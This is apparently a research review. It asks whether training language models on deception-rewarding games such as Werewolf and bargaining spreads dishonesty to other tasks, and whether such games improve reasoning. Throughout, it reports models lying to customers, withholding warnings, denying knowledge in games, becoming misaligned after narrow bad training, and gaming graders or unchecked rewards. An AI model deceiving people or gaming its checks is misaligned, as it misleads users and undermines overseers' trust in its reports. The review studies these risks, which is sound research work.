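Other experiments reward persuasion directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different personality, chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the winning pitch and the reasoning behind it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches. The researchers did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and social media posts for simulated readers. After training, GPT-4o checked the models' new messages for false or harmful content.

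The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. The 6.3% increase in sales means customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained model's. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is relative, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand.

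Each pair also combines figures from different training runs. In the run that increased sales by 6.3%, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen. The table pairs figures from the same run, all using the second version of the method.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | False content before | False content after |
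|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Success with audiences was less closely tied to false content than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more persuasive, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. El and Zou tested one case on people and confirmed the gain in persuasion, as participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

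El and Zou tested for lying on the same tasks they had trained the models to do, using new products, candidates and news stories. Their results show that rewarding persuasion can lead a model to lie where lying may help it persuade, but not whether a model trained on sales pitches becomes less honest when it summarises a document.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives some contrary evidence. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, the model plays a customer-service agent for a company that would rather not give customers what they are owed, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model what the customer is owed. They include the conversation in the lie rate only if the model answers correctly, which separates most lies from ignorance.

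The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways, some of which rewarded conversations that ended as the company wanted. The untrained model lied in 51% of the test conversations. After three kinds of training on the company's preferred outcome, it lied in 50%, 52% and 53%. With one method, rewarding the outcome the customer was owed lowered the lying rate to 40%, the only clear change in that rate.

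These results don't show that rewarding dishonest outcomes is harmless. Only 10% of the untrained model's conversations ended as the company wanted, compared with 49% that ended with the customer getting what they were owed, so training had few examples of the company's preferred outcome to reinforce. The runs were also short, and the margins of error don't rule out increases of 8 to 10 points.

In another experiment, the researchers selected training conversations by whether GPT-5.1 had found a lie in them. The model again didn't clearly lie more often, but its lies succeeded more often. A lie counts as successful if the customer fails to catch it and, in most of the test's settings, also doesn't get what they are owed. The success rate rose from 41% to 77% after fine-tuning on conversations with lies, and to 76% after fine-tuning on conversations without them. Since the increase was nearly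 the same in both cases, the researchers attribute it to fine-tuning on these conversations, not to rewarding lies.

That increase comes from control conversations in which the model had no incentive to lie, and its size is uncertain. The margin of error runs from about 11 to 63 points, and in another batch of the same test, the untrained model's success rate was 48% instead of 41%. The test cases were new but came from the same eight kinds of customer service as the training cases, so this study doesn't measure spread to unrelated tasks either.

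### Bad answers in one subject and lies in another

The clearest evidence that dishonesty can spread comes from training models by imitation. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, and then behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether that wider bad behaviour includes lying.

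They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, and trained comparison models on good answers in the same subjects. They then tested the models on MASK, a benchmark that poses a question neutrally to establish what the model believes, then repeats it in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something else. A higher score means the model stuck to its beliefs more often.

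On MASK's factual questions, the model scored 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. The scores were 38.0 after wrong medical advice and 55.1 after correct advice. On MASK's prompts to spread disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it. On a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, the deception rate was 34.5% after training on seriously wrong medical advice and 22.2% after good advice. After training on the most insecure code, it was 26.8%, the same as for the untrained model.

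A small amount of bad data may be enough to make a model less honest on other tasks. When 1% of an otherwise ordinary training set was wrong medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score on MASK fell 25% below the original model's, and Llama's fell 8%. The effect doesn't grow steadily with the amount of bad data. Llama's deception rate on DeceptionBench was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Scores on mathematics and programming tests barely changed with up to 20% bad data, so a developer who checked only those would miss the loss of honesty.

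These experiments include the comparison missing from the Werewolf test, and they show that narrow training can make a model less honest on other tasks. But dishonesty was more likely to spread in these experiments than it would be from a game, because the models learned to copy bad answers given to people who expected good ones, whereas the rules of Werewolf call for lying.

Bad behavior can also spread to other tasks but appear only when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the remark was about a fishing trip instead.

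The same pattern appeared with insecure code. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, with up to 90% insecure code, gave harmful answers to standard test questions at most 0.4% of the time. When a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%. Further training on 10,000 helpful and honest conversations did not fully remove this behaviour.

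If these results also hold for games, a model could pass an ordinary honesty test and still lie when a task looks like the game it trained on. AI-LieDar's conversations give the assistant something to hide, as a hidden-role game does, but they have no teams, votes or opponents. A model might lie more in a test that looked more like Werewolf.

### How much models deceive before any game training

Language models already deceive in games without being trained to, so an honesty score after training means little without the same model's score beforehand. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models in a game with four players and four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to a player alone, 1 point each to two players and nothing to a larger group. The fourth is a "death room", where a player loses 1 point. Only one player knows which room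 that is, and the players talk before choosing their rooms.

The informed player can share the warning and still try to claim a food room alone, yet the models behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. More capable models from the same company were not reliably more honest.

Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include staying silent. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld the information, while the two Claude models usually suggested the death room to another player. Only one of the 392 games was classified as involving a false statement about a room's safety or the player's own knowledge, and three more as involving an offer to take the death room that the player then broke. Counting only these two categories would give a deception rate near 1%.

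The deception rate also depends on what the other players know. When Casey and colleagues told all four players that one of them knew the location, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5 and from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of games with false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the player who knew the location denied knowing it.

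*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a simulated sustainability game where agents announce their next move and can attack one another. The share of false announcements rose from 44% without permission to lie to 65% with it. Most of the increase came from agents announcing an attack on one target and then attacking another. The rate at which agents promised peace and then attacked, the clearest betrayal in the game, hardly changed.

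*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that adapt without changes to their weights. Two agents bid for a client's contract. Each has a private description of its real abilities, but the client sees only their claims. After a session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions.

Ying and colleagues report that deceptive strategies carried over to unseen tasks better than honest ones. Before any rewriting, and with no mention of deception in the prompt, 84% to 94% of single bids contained at least one false claim, depending on the model. When the rules allowed deception, one round of rewriting raised Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate from 12% to 56%, and it made false claims more often.

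This is a limited kind of spread, because only written advice carries over, and a developer can read and delete it. The result shows that competition favours lying when the client can't check the claims, but not that reinforcement learning on such a game would make the model dishonest in other work.

### "It is only a game"

Researchers who train models on hidden-role games often defend the deception as part of the rules. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trains Werewolf players, compares the deception to bluffing in poker. Another Werewolf paper, *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), states that its text-only system doesn't directly transfer to broader applications without additional safeguards. Neither paper supports its statement with a measurement of honesty outside the game.

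*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sorts deceptive systems into risk levels. It places Solly, a program that learned Liar's Poker through self-play, at the lowest level because Solly's deception depends on features of the game that ordinary life lacks. It places Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, one level higher.

The argument works well for a program like Solly, which can only play its game. But a language model uses the same weights and the same English to play Werewolf and to answer a customer. Whether it also lies outside the game depends on whether it has learned "lie when you are a werewolf" or "lie when it helps you win", and the game rewards both equally.

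Some evidence suggests that rewarded lying doesn't spread to other tasks. The model that He and colleagues trained got better at hiding from its training opponent but not from a new one, so even its skill at deception transferred poorly. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' success as impostors in a hidden-role game with their honesty on MASK and found no significant relationship. But with only 12 models, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate one. The study also compared finished models rather than following one model through training.

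Casey and colleagues found that two methods for making models more honest, taken from earlier research outside the game, also reduced deception inside it. One adjusts the model's internal activity towards honesty as it writes, and the other fine-tunes the model to prefer honest answers. Qwen3.6-27B behaved deceptively in 86% of games without either method, in none with the strongest version of the first, and in 6% with the second. If honesty training outside a game changes behaviour inside it, a developer can't assume that dishonesty learned in a game won't spread to other tasks.

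Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take deception less seriously because it knows it is playing a game. Telling the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal made a substantial difference to only one model, Claude Opus 5, whose deception rate fell from 100% to 76%. The models may have ignored the warning because nobody really dies in a game, or because they gave harm to others little weight compared with their score. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and only the first would be reassuring.

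### Telling the model that lying is allowed here

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model from carrying behaviour it learns in a game over to other tasks. During training, developers use the prompt to request the unwanted behaviour or to tell the model that it is permitted. They remove that part of the prompt when the model goes into use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method with training answers that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model both habits. If every training prompt begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English, still often in capitals. They argue that because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

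In a second example, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the method, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included the instruction, the model never used Spanish.

Tan and colleagues also tested the method on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced harmful answers on unrelated topics for all three of their datasets. But even without the prompt, the models kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. A similarly general instruction might keep a model trained on Werewolf from lying in other tasks while still letting it lie in Werewolf. That would suit a developer who cares only about the other tasks.

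Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the method reduced bad habits in four settings, including programs that cheat on tests and agreement with users who are wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. This did not hold in the fifth case because no instruction got that model to cheat.

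Both papers fine-tuned models on fixed examples, whereas training on games usually uses reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is closer to that case, because it rewarded models for solving tasks and let them learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. This increased misbehaviour on other tests. Inoculation prompting reduced the spread, but teaching the models a belief through synthetic documents before the reinforcement learning didn't, even though tests suggested they had accepted it. A developer therefore probably can't replace the instruction in each game with general documents about why lying is acceptable in games.

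No published experiment appears to have tried inoculation prompting on a game that rewards lying. Hidden-role games may already include a weak version of it, since the model reads in its prompt that it is a werewolf and wins by staying hidden. That could be one reason outright falsehoods did not increase in He and colleagues' test. A bargaining prompt that contains only an instruction to get the highest score lacks this explanation for lying, so lying learned that way may be more likely to spread to other tasks.

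The method also has the weakness that Dubiński and colleagues found in mixed training data. After inoculation, their models looked well behaved on standard tests, but the original instruction brought the bad behaviour back. So did harmless instructions with a similar form, and even some with the opposite meaning. This happened with several datasets, including Obvious Lies. Training on the model's own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, both normal in self-play, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

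A model trained on negotiation games might lie when given prompts that a business might write. An instruction to sell a client's car for the best price gives the model a role, a goal, private information and someone to bargain with, just as the games did. Adding "be honest with the buyer" might not prevent lying if the rest of the prompt still looks like the games.

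## How far the reasoning gains depend on the kind of game

If a game that rewards lying can make a model less honest in other work, a developer needs a good reason to train on it. Better reasoning would be the obvious one, but only if the game's payoff type causes the improvement. The table lists the main training experiments, with changes in percentage points.

| Study and model | Payoff type | Training | Reasoning change | Honesty tested? |
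|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Zero-sum | Self-play | +10.5, eight tests | No |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Zero-sum | Self-play | +1.4, eight tests | No |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Zero-sum | Self-play | +2.8 (Tic-Tac-Toe), +0.6 (poker), seven tests | No |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Cooperative | Self-play | +1.3, seven tests | No |
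| Ramesh and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Cooperative | Rated moves | +1.3, AIME 2025 | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Zero-sum word game | Imitation, then self-play | +3.4, eight tests | No |
| *GIFT*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mixed set of payoff tables | Reward for equilibrium play | +3.6, MATH500 | No |
| *Vision-Zero*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hidden-role | Self-play | +3.2 to +3.4, six visual tests | No |
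| Liao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | All three | Filtered self-play | Not tested | In the game only |
| Piche and colleagues, several small models | Mixed-motive | Self-play | Not tested | In the game only |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Hidden-role | Mostly fixed partners | Not tested | Yes |

None of these studies measured both general reasoning and honesty outside the game.

The starting model affects the gains more than anything else in the table. Liu and colleagues trained two models on the same games with the same method, and the gains differ by nine points. A fair comparison of payoff types therefore has to hold the model fixed, as Yuan and colleagues did. In their results, the gain from Hanabi, the cooperative game, falls between the gains from Tic-Tac-Toe and poker, so the two competitive games differ more from each other than either does from Hanabi.

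The learning rule can matter as much as the game. Yuan and colleagues also trained a second Tic-Tac-Toe specialist with MT-GRPO, an alternative method that compares each reward only with other rewards from the same turn. Its average was 1.2 points lower than the first specialist's in debate and 1.1 points lower in AutoGen. Switching from Tic-Tac-Toe to Hanabi changed those averages by 1.3 and 1.4 points, in opposite directions.

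### Learning where to write the answer

A benchmark score depends on a program that extracts the model's answer from its output. If training teaches a model to put its answer where the program can find it, the score rises even if the answers are no better.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much answer format affects reported gains by scoring the same outputs in two ways. The first used programs copied from public code, some of which read only answers inside a box marker. The second used a program that also accepts answers stated in ordinary text. On one set of science questions, the gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with the first method and 9.8 with the second, so the other 20.8 points came from format.

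Lyu compared four 7B models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, scores from the public grading programs rose by an average of 22.5 points, and 82% of that gain came from changes in answer format. When language models read the answers instead, format's share was 77%. The format effect was close to zero on open-ended mathematics problems, where the models already boxed nearly all their answers, and in a pair of 32B models.

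Training on games can teach the same habit. In one failed run that Liu and colleagues describe, the model's output shrank to the word "bet" in a box, which suggests that their models write game moves in the same kind of box that many mathematics graders read. Part of the gain for Octothinker-8B-Base, a Llama-family model, also looks like a format effect. It started at 22.1% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the grader probably failed to find many of its answers. After training, it gained an average of 15.1 points on the two multiple-choice tests but only 5.7 on the six mathematics tests.

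The Qwen results are less exposed to this problem on multiple-choice tests, because Liu and colleagues gave the untrained models worked examples before the test questions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat this kind of prompting, which requires no training. Format also can't explain the whole SPIRAL gain, since the models trained against Mistral and Gemini practised the same format but did worse than the self-play model.

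Imitation may account for more of the gain. Training Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate recorded games raised its score from 39.5 to 46.1, about two-thirds of the gain from self-play. The recordings came from a stronger model, so they may have taught better reasoning as well as format, but Qwen3-8B-Base improved without playing against an opponent.

Among Yuan and colleagues' solo results, the doubtful one is on AQUA, the multiple-choice algebra set that accounted for most of the generalist's improvement. They scored it with one of the public programs that Lyu examined. That program also searches the text for an answer letter, so a large format effect is less likely. Rescoring the saved answers would show whether format affected the result, without new training.

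### Improvement under random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but decided by coin toss whether to reward each answer. The model's MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any boxed answer raised it by 13.8. Llama and OLMo models usually gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

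Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the model. They find that clipping can strengthen behaviors the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information. One such behavior was writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without it. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

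More frequent use of code can't fully explain the gain from random rewards. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, using code every time would raise the overall score from 49.4% to 60.9%, only about half of that gain.

Memorised test questions may explain some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found steady improvement only with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, partly because other researchers have found gains in strong models outside the Qwen family.

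Most of the game experiments also use Qwen models and older mathematics tests, so some of their gains could be unrelated to the games. Liu and colleagues respond that training against a random opponent failed, even though it also provided randomised rewards.

The random-opponent control answers the objection only in part. The learner kept losing because it broke the required format, so its rewards were nearly constant. That makes the run more like training with a fixed reward than training with rewards set by a coin toss. When Shao and colleagues gave every answer a reward of zero, the model didn't change, because there was no difference in reward between answers to learn from.

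The runs against Mistral and Gemini are more persuasive. The learner both won and lost games against Gemini, yet this training raised its benchmark scores less than self-play did. A direct test would shuffle the results between games before each update and leave the rest of self-play unchanged. If the model still improved at mathematics, winning would not be the cause.

### The size of a chance difference

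Yuan and colleagues' Tic-Tac-Toe specialist scored 2.2 points higher than their poker specialist when each was used alone. To interpret that difference, we need to know how large a gap chance would produce between two equally good models.

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The AIME has 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. At 40% correct, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or 8.9 points. For the difference between two such scores, it is 8.9 × √2, or about 12.6 points.

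Averaging seven tests helps, but not as much as one might expect, because each test counts equally. The error of the average is

(1/7) × √(sum of the seven squared errors)

The standard error is about 9 points on the AIME, about 7 on the 40-question AMC, and 3.5 or less on each of the other five tests. This gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for one specialist's average and 2.5 for the difference between two specialists' averages. The 95% range for the Tic-Tac-Toe specialist's lead is therefore about −2.7 to +7.0 points.

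That calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. But both models answered the same questions and probably tended to miss the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the error would fall to about 1.7 points. The gap would still be only 1.2 times the error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues average 32 attempts at each AIME and AMC problem. This removes most of the luck in a single attempt, but each test still covers only 30 or 40 problems. The result could also change if the researchers trained the model again with a different random seed. Averaging more attempts doesn't measure that variation, which comes on top of the 2.5 points.

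### Gains from solo games and puzzles

Several experiments have trained models on games without an opponent. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles both images and text, on two tasks. In Rotation, the model sees two views of an object and decides whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. In Snake, it sees a board and names the best and worst next moves. The board has two snakes, but the model never plays a match during training.

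Training on both tasks raised the model's average score on mathematics and geometry tests from 46.3 to 53.9. Most of the improvement was in geometry, where its score rose from 44.8 to 57.1. Its average on the three mathematics tests rose from 47.7 to 50.6, about the same as the 50.1 scored by a similar model trained on mathematics problems.

Xie and colleagues also ran the control that SPIRAL lacks, replacing the correct Snake moves with random ones. The mathematics score stayed at 47.5, so arbitrary rewards were not enough to raise it. But their usual prompts contained hints written by GPT-4o, such as to calculate the distance to each apple. Training on Snake alone raised the score to 49.4 with the hints and only to 48.0 without them, so the hints may have contributed more to the gain than the game did.

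In the *Vision-Zero* comparison described earlier, a model trained on Snake and rotation puzzles gained more than half as much as the hidden-role models.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence in *GlyphBench*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 solo game tasks, including navigation, arcade and survival games drawn as grids of text symbols. They used the same method to train copies of the model on 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems. All the models then made three attempts at each of 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection covering algebra, geometry, graphs and puzzles.

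| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming problems | 58.98% |
| Mathematics problems | 62.29% |
| Solo games | 63.48% |

Training on games beat training on mathematics by 1.19 points on Reasoning Gym, with a 95% range of 0.38 to 2.02. The test has enough problems to distinguish a gap of about one point from chance in the test questions, but the gap could still come from variation between training runs. Some Reasoning Gym problems are games, which may favour the game-trained model. Results on MathArena, a set of recent mathematics competitions, and on a software engineering test were inconclusive.

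The best evidence on hard mathematics comes from training on puzzles. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained an OLMo model, so the Qwen-specific problems are less of a concern. They first had it imitate another model's solutions to four kinds of logic puzzle, then used reinforcement learning on the same kinds of puzzle. Neither stage included mathematics problems. They measured how many of 100 olympiad-level problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

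| Stage | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% |
| After imitation | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 29% |
| With a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36% |

The total gain of 20 points is more than three times its standard error, but each step of 6 or 7 points is only about one standard error. Maniparambil and colleagues also classified the model's reasoning on these problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking, but it cut tentative guesses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The bonus restored much of the guessing and backtracking. A developer can therefore change how a model reasons by changing the reward for good solutions, without changing the game or adding a player.

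Some solo games don't help, as Cheng and colleagues found with Guess My City. But the successful solo experiments show that models can make gains of about this size without an opponent or a partner. Other players may matter more for coordination, which these studies did not test.

### What is known about larger models

The models in the table with reported reasoning changes have 4 to 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues also trained 8B models, but no published comparison of payoff types appears to test transfer in much larger models. The negotiation experiment described earlier used a 30-billion-parameter model and reported success at bargaining.

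By late 2026, frontier models had largely saturated tests such as MATH500 and the AIME. Even the 8B model that Yuan and colleagues started from scored 95% on MATH500 in debate before any game training, which left little room to improve. The size of the gain for a frontier model is therefore unknown.

Size alone may not be the obstacle, since Liu and colleagues' 4B and 8B base models gained about the same. Earlier reasoning training looks more important, because their DeepSeek model, which had already had such training, gained little, and a frontier model has had far more. The *GlyphBench* result is more encouraging because a recent 4B model gained 7.4 points, though on a broader set of problems. Liu and colleagues also found that gains levelled off in longer runs, so more training on the same simple games may not help much.

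### An experiment that would settle the question

The cleanest design would start from Liao and colleagues' bargaining game and change only λ, the weight on the other player's score. In the worked example, a believed lie moved 2 points from Ben to Ann, which changes her reward by

2 − 2λ

The reward for lying therefore grows steadily as λ falls. Researchers could train at λ = 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. The intermediate values are useful because the fully zero-sum version (λ = −1) may stall again. At λ = −0.5, the even 8–8 deal still gives each player a reward of 4, so both have a reason to agree.

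Two control groups would answer the other objections. In one, the model would treat the bargaining game as a solo puzzle, seeing both players' values and looking for the best division. In the other, it would play the ordinary game but learn from shuffled results.

Every group should start from the same model, use the same learning rule and generate the same amount of text. Giving each group the same number of games would not be enough, because cooperative dialogues grew longer in the original experiment. The researchers would also need to put the rewards on a common scale, so that λ doesn't change the size of the updates.

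The number of runs depends on how much results vary between seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of D points, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/D²

runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs. For a 2-point difference, that means four runs per group if s is 1 point and 16 if s is 2. Nobody has published a good estimate of s for these games, so a small pilot would have to come first. At the cost of a SPIRAL run on a 4B model, seven groups of four would take about 5,600 chip-hours. Repeating the main groups with a model from outside the Qwen family would guard against results peculiar to Qwen.

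The researchers should test reasoning on several thousand new problems, before and after training, and score the answers with two different programs. They should also test honesty both times, using some prompts that resemble the bargaining game and some that don't, and count misleading omissions as well as false statements.

The game program has access to each player's true values, so it can check every claim about them. It can also help separate lies from mistakes, which Liao and colleagues' measure could not do, because lies should mostly favour the speaker, while careless errors should hurt the speaker about as often as they help.

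## How a developer can choose a set of training games

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer has to choose training games on incomplete evidence. The large AI companies have published little that would help.

### What AI companies have disclosed

Google DeepMind has openly tested language models on games that involve deception. It runs Game Arena, a public platform where models play one another, with Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* presents the platform as a way to evaluate models. Every model plays every other model many times, and anyone can inspect the code that connects the models to the games.

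Game Arena began with chess. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced the addition of poker and Werewolf in February 2026. Models play Werewolf as both villagers and werewolves, so the game tests how well they detect manipulation and how well they deceive. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in the Werewolf ranking.

Kelly describes these games as benchmarks and a safe setting for research on deception, and does not mention training models on them. The high rankings could reflect general ability alone. But a public ranking gives companies a reason to train models to play these games well, and in Werewolf that would include training them to deceive.

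Companies have trained other systems on games. Liu and colleagues trace their method to programs such as AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, which learned Go and Dota 2 through self-play, but neither was a general-purpose language model. SPIRAL has co-authors at a company laboratory, Sea AI Lab, but it trained small open models for research, so it doesn't show how any company trains its commercial models. These disclosures don't establish whether a commercial language model has learned from poker, Hanabi or Werewolf.

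### Two-player competition or a shared score

Liu and colleagues defend two-player competition largely because it saves people the work of writing problems and grading answers. They also distinguish SPIRAL from Cicero and from agents trained to win at Werewolf. SPIRAL uses competition to develop reasoning habits that are useful elsewhere, so the finished model doesn't need to be good at poker.

The main objection to training a model only on zero-sum games is that it never practises cooperation. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that research should not focus too heavily on inherently rivalrous games. There are 144 games with two players and two moves each, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Yet around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations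 in machine learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that rewarding agents for doing better than others could favour spite, aggression and dishonesty, but lists this among the questions that remain largely unanswered. Yuan and colleagues found that training a model on Tic-Tac-Toe, a zero-sum game, made it better at Hanabi, a cooperative one.

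Shared-score games look more like an assistant's job. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a person and an AI system that wants what the person wants have entirely common interests. Neither gains by misleading the other, and communication is easiest in that situation.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that games with a shared score are a particularly easy case. Real relationships almost always mix common and conflicting interests, and a model trained only with partners that share its score has no experience with one that tries to exploit it. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of both scores had this weakness. Self-play on a shared score can also produce private conventions that outsiders misread.

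### The case for mixed-motive games

A model can learn some skills only from games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a car that needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another driver may be willing to make room, but only if the car will move on instead of staying in that driver's lane. Both can gain if the car can make a believable promise to move on and the other driver can judge whether to trust it. A model can't learn these skills from poker or Hanabi, and AI agents that act for particular people will often face such problems.

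*Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, argues that AI systems are moving from conversations with a single user, which are mostly cooperative, to dealings with many people and agents whose goals differ. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate. Piche and colleagues mention that AI companies' web crawlers, competing to download training data, accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

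A negotiator can do well without being ruthless. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which analysed a large competition between AI negotiators, found that warmer negotiators tended to reach more deals and get more value. This correlation doesn't show that warmth caused the better results, and a warm negotiator can still lie.

The best argument against Dafoe and colleagues' proposal is their own warning that it may be hard to train skill in cooperation without also training skill in coercion. To communicate well when interests conflict, a model must learn to send messages that others accept as honest, and to tell honest messages from deceptive ones. A deceiver needs the same two abilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a 2021 experiment by Blumenkamp and Prorok in which an agent in a mixed-motive setting learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel.

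Simple dilemmas may also be poor preparation for real ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that current models respond strongly to how a game is worded and probably know the classic games from their training text. It adds that models may cooperate only because they are not yet good at pursuing their own goals. The foundation makes these points about tests, but they apply to training too. A model that learns to keep its word in the prisoner's dilemma may not do so when it buys office supplies.

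### Mathematics, code and puzzles only

A developer can also choose solo games and puzzles, which have produced reasoning gains of roughly the same size as social games and give the model no partner to betray. This is the simplest option and often a good one, but it does not guarantee that the model learns to be honest.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study rewards for answers nobody has checked. Suppose a model has to say whether a program works. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input that makes the program fail, a checker can confirm this. But tests can never fully confirm the answer "correct". So if the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no fault, it is also rewarded for giving that answer about every faulty program that passes the tests.

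Let b be the reward for an unchecked "correct", r the reward for a confirmed fault, and p the chance that the model's attempt to demonstrate a fault succeeds. On a faulty program that the tests miss, saying "correct" earns b for certain, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty should survive if

pr/b > 1

If b = 0.5, r = 1 and p = 0.4, the ratio pr/b is 0.8. Suppose three of eight answers to a problem say "correct" and five attempt to show the fault. The expected average reward is then (3 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.4)/8, or about 0.44. The advantage is about +0.06 for the false answers and averages about −0.04 for the honest attempts, so training makes the false answer more common. If the developer raises r to 1.5, the average reward for an honest attempt rises to 0.6 and the ratio to 1.2, so training makes honest attempts more common instead.

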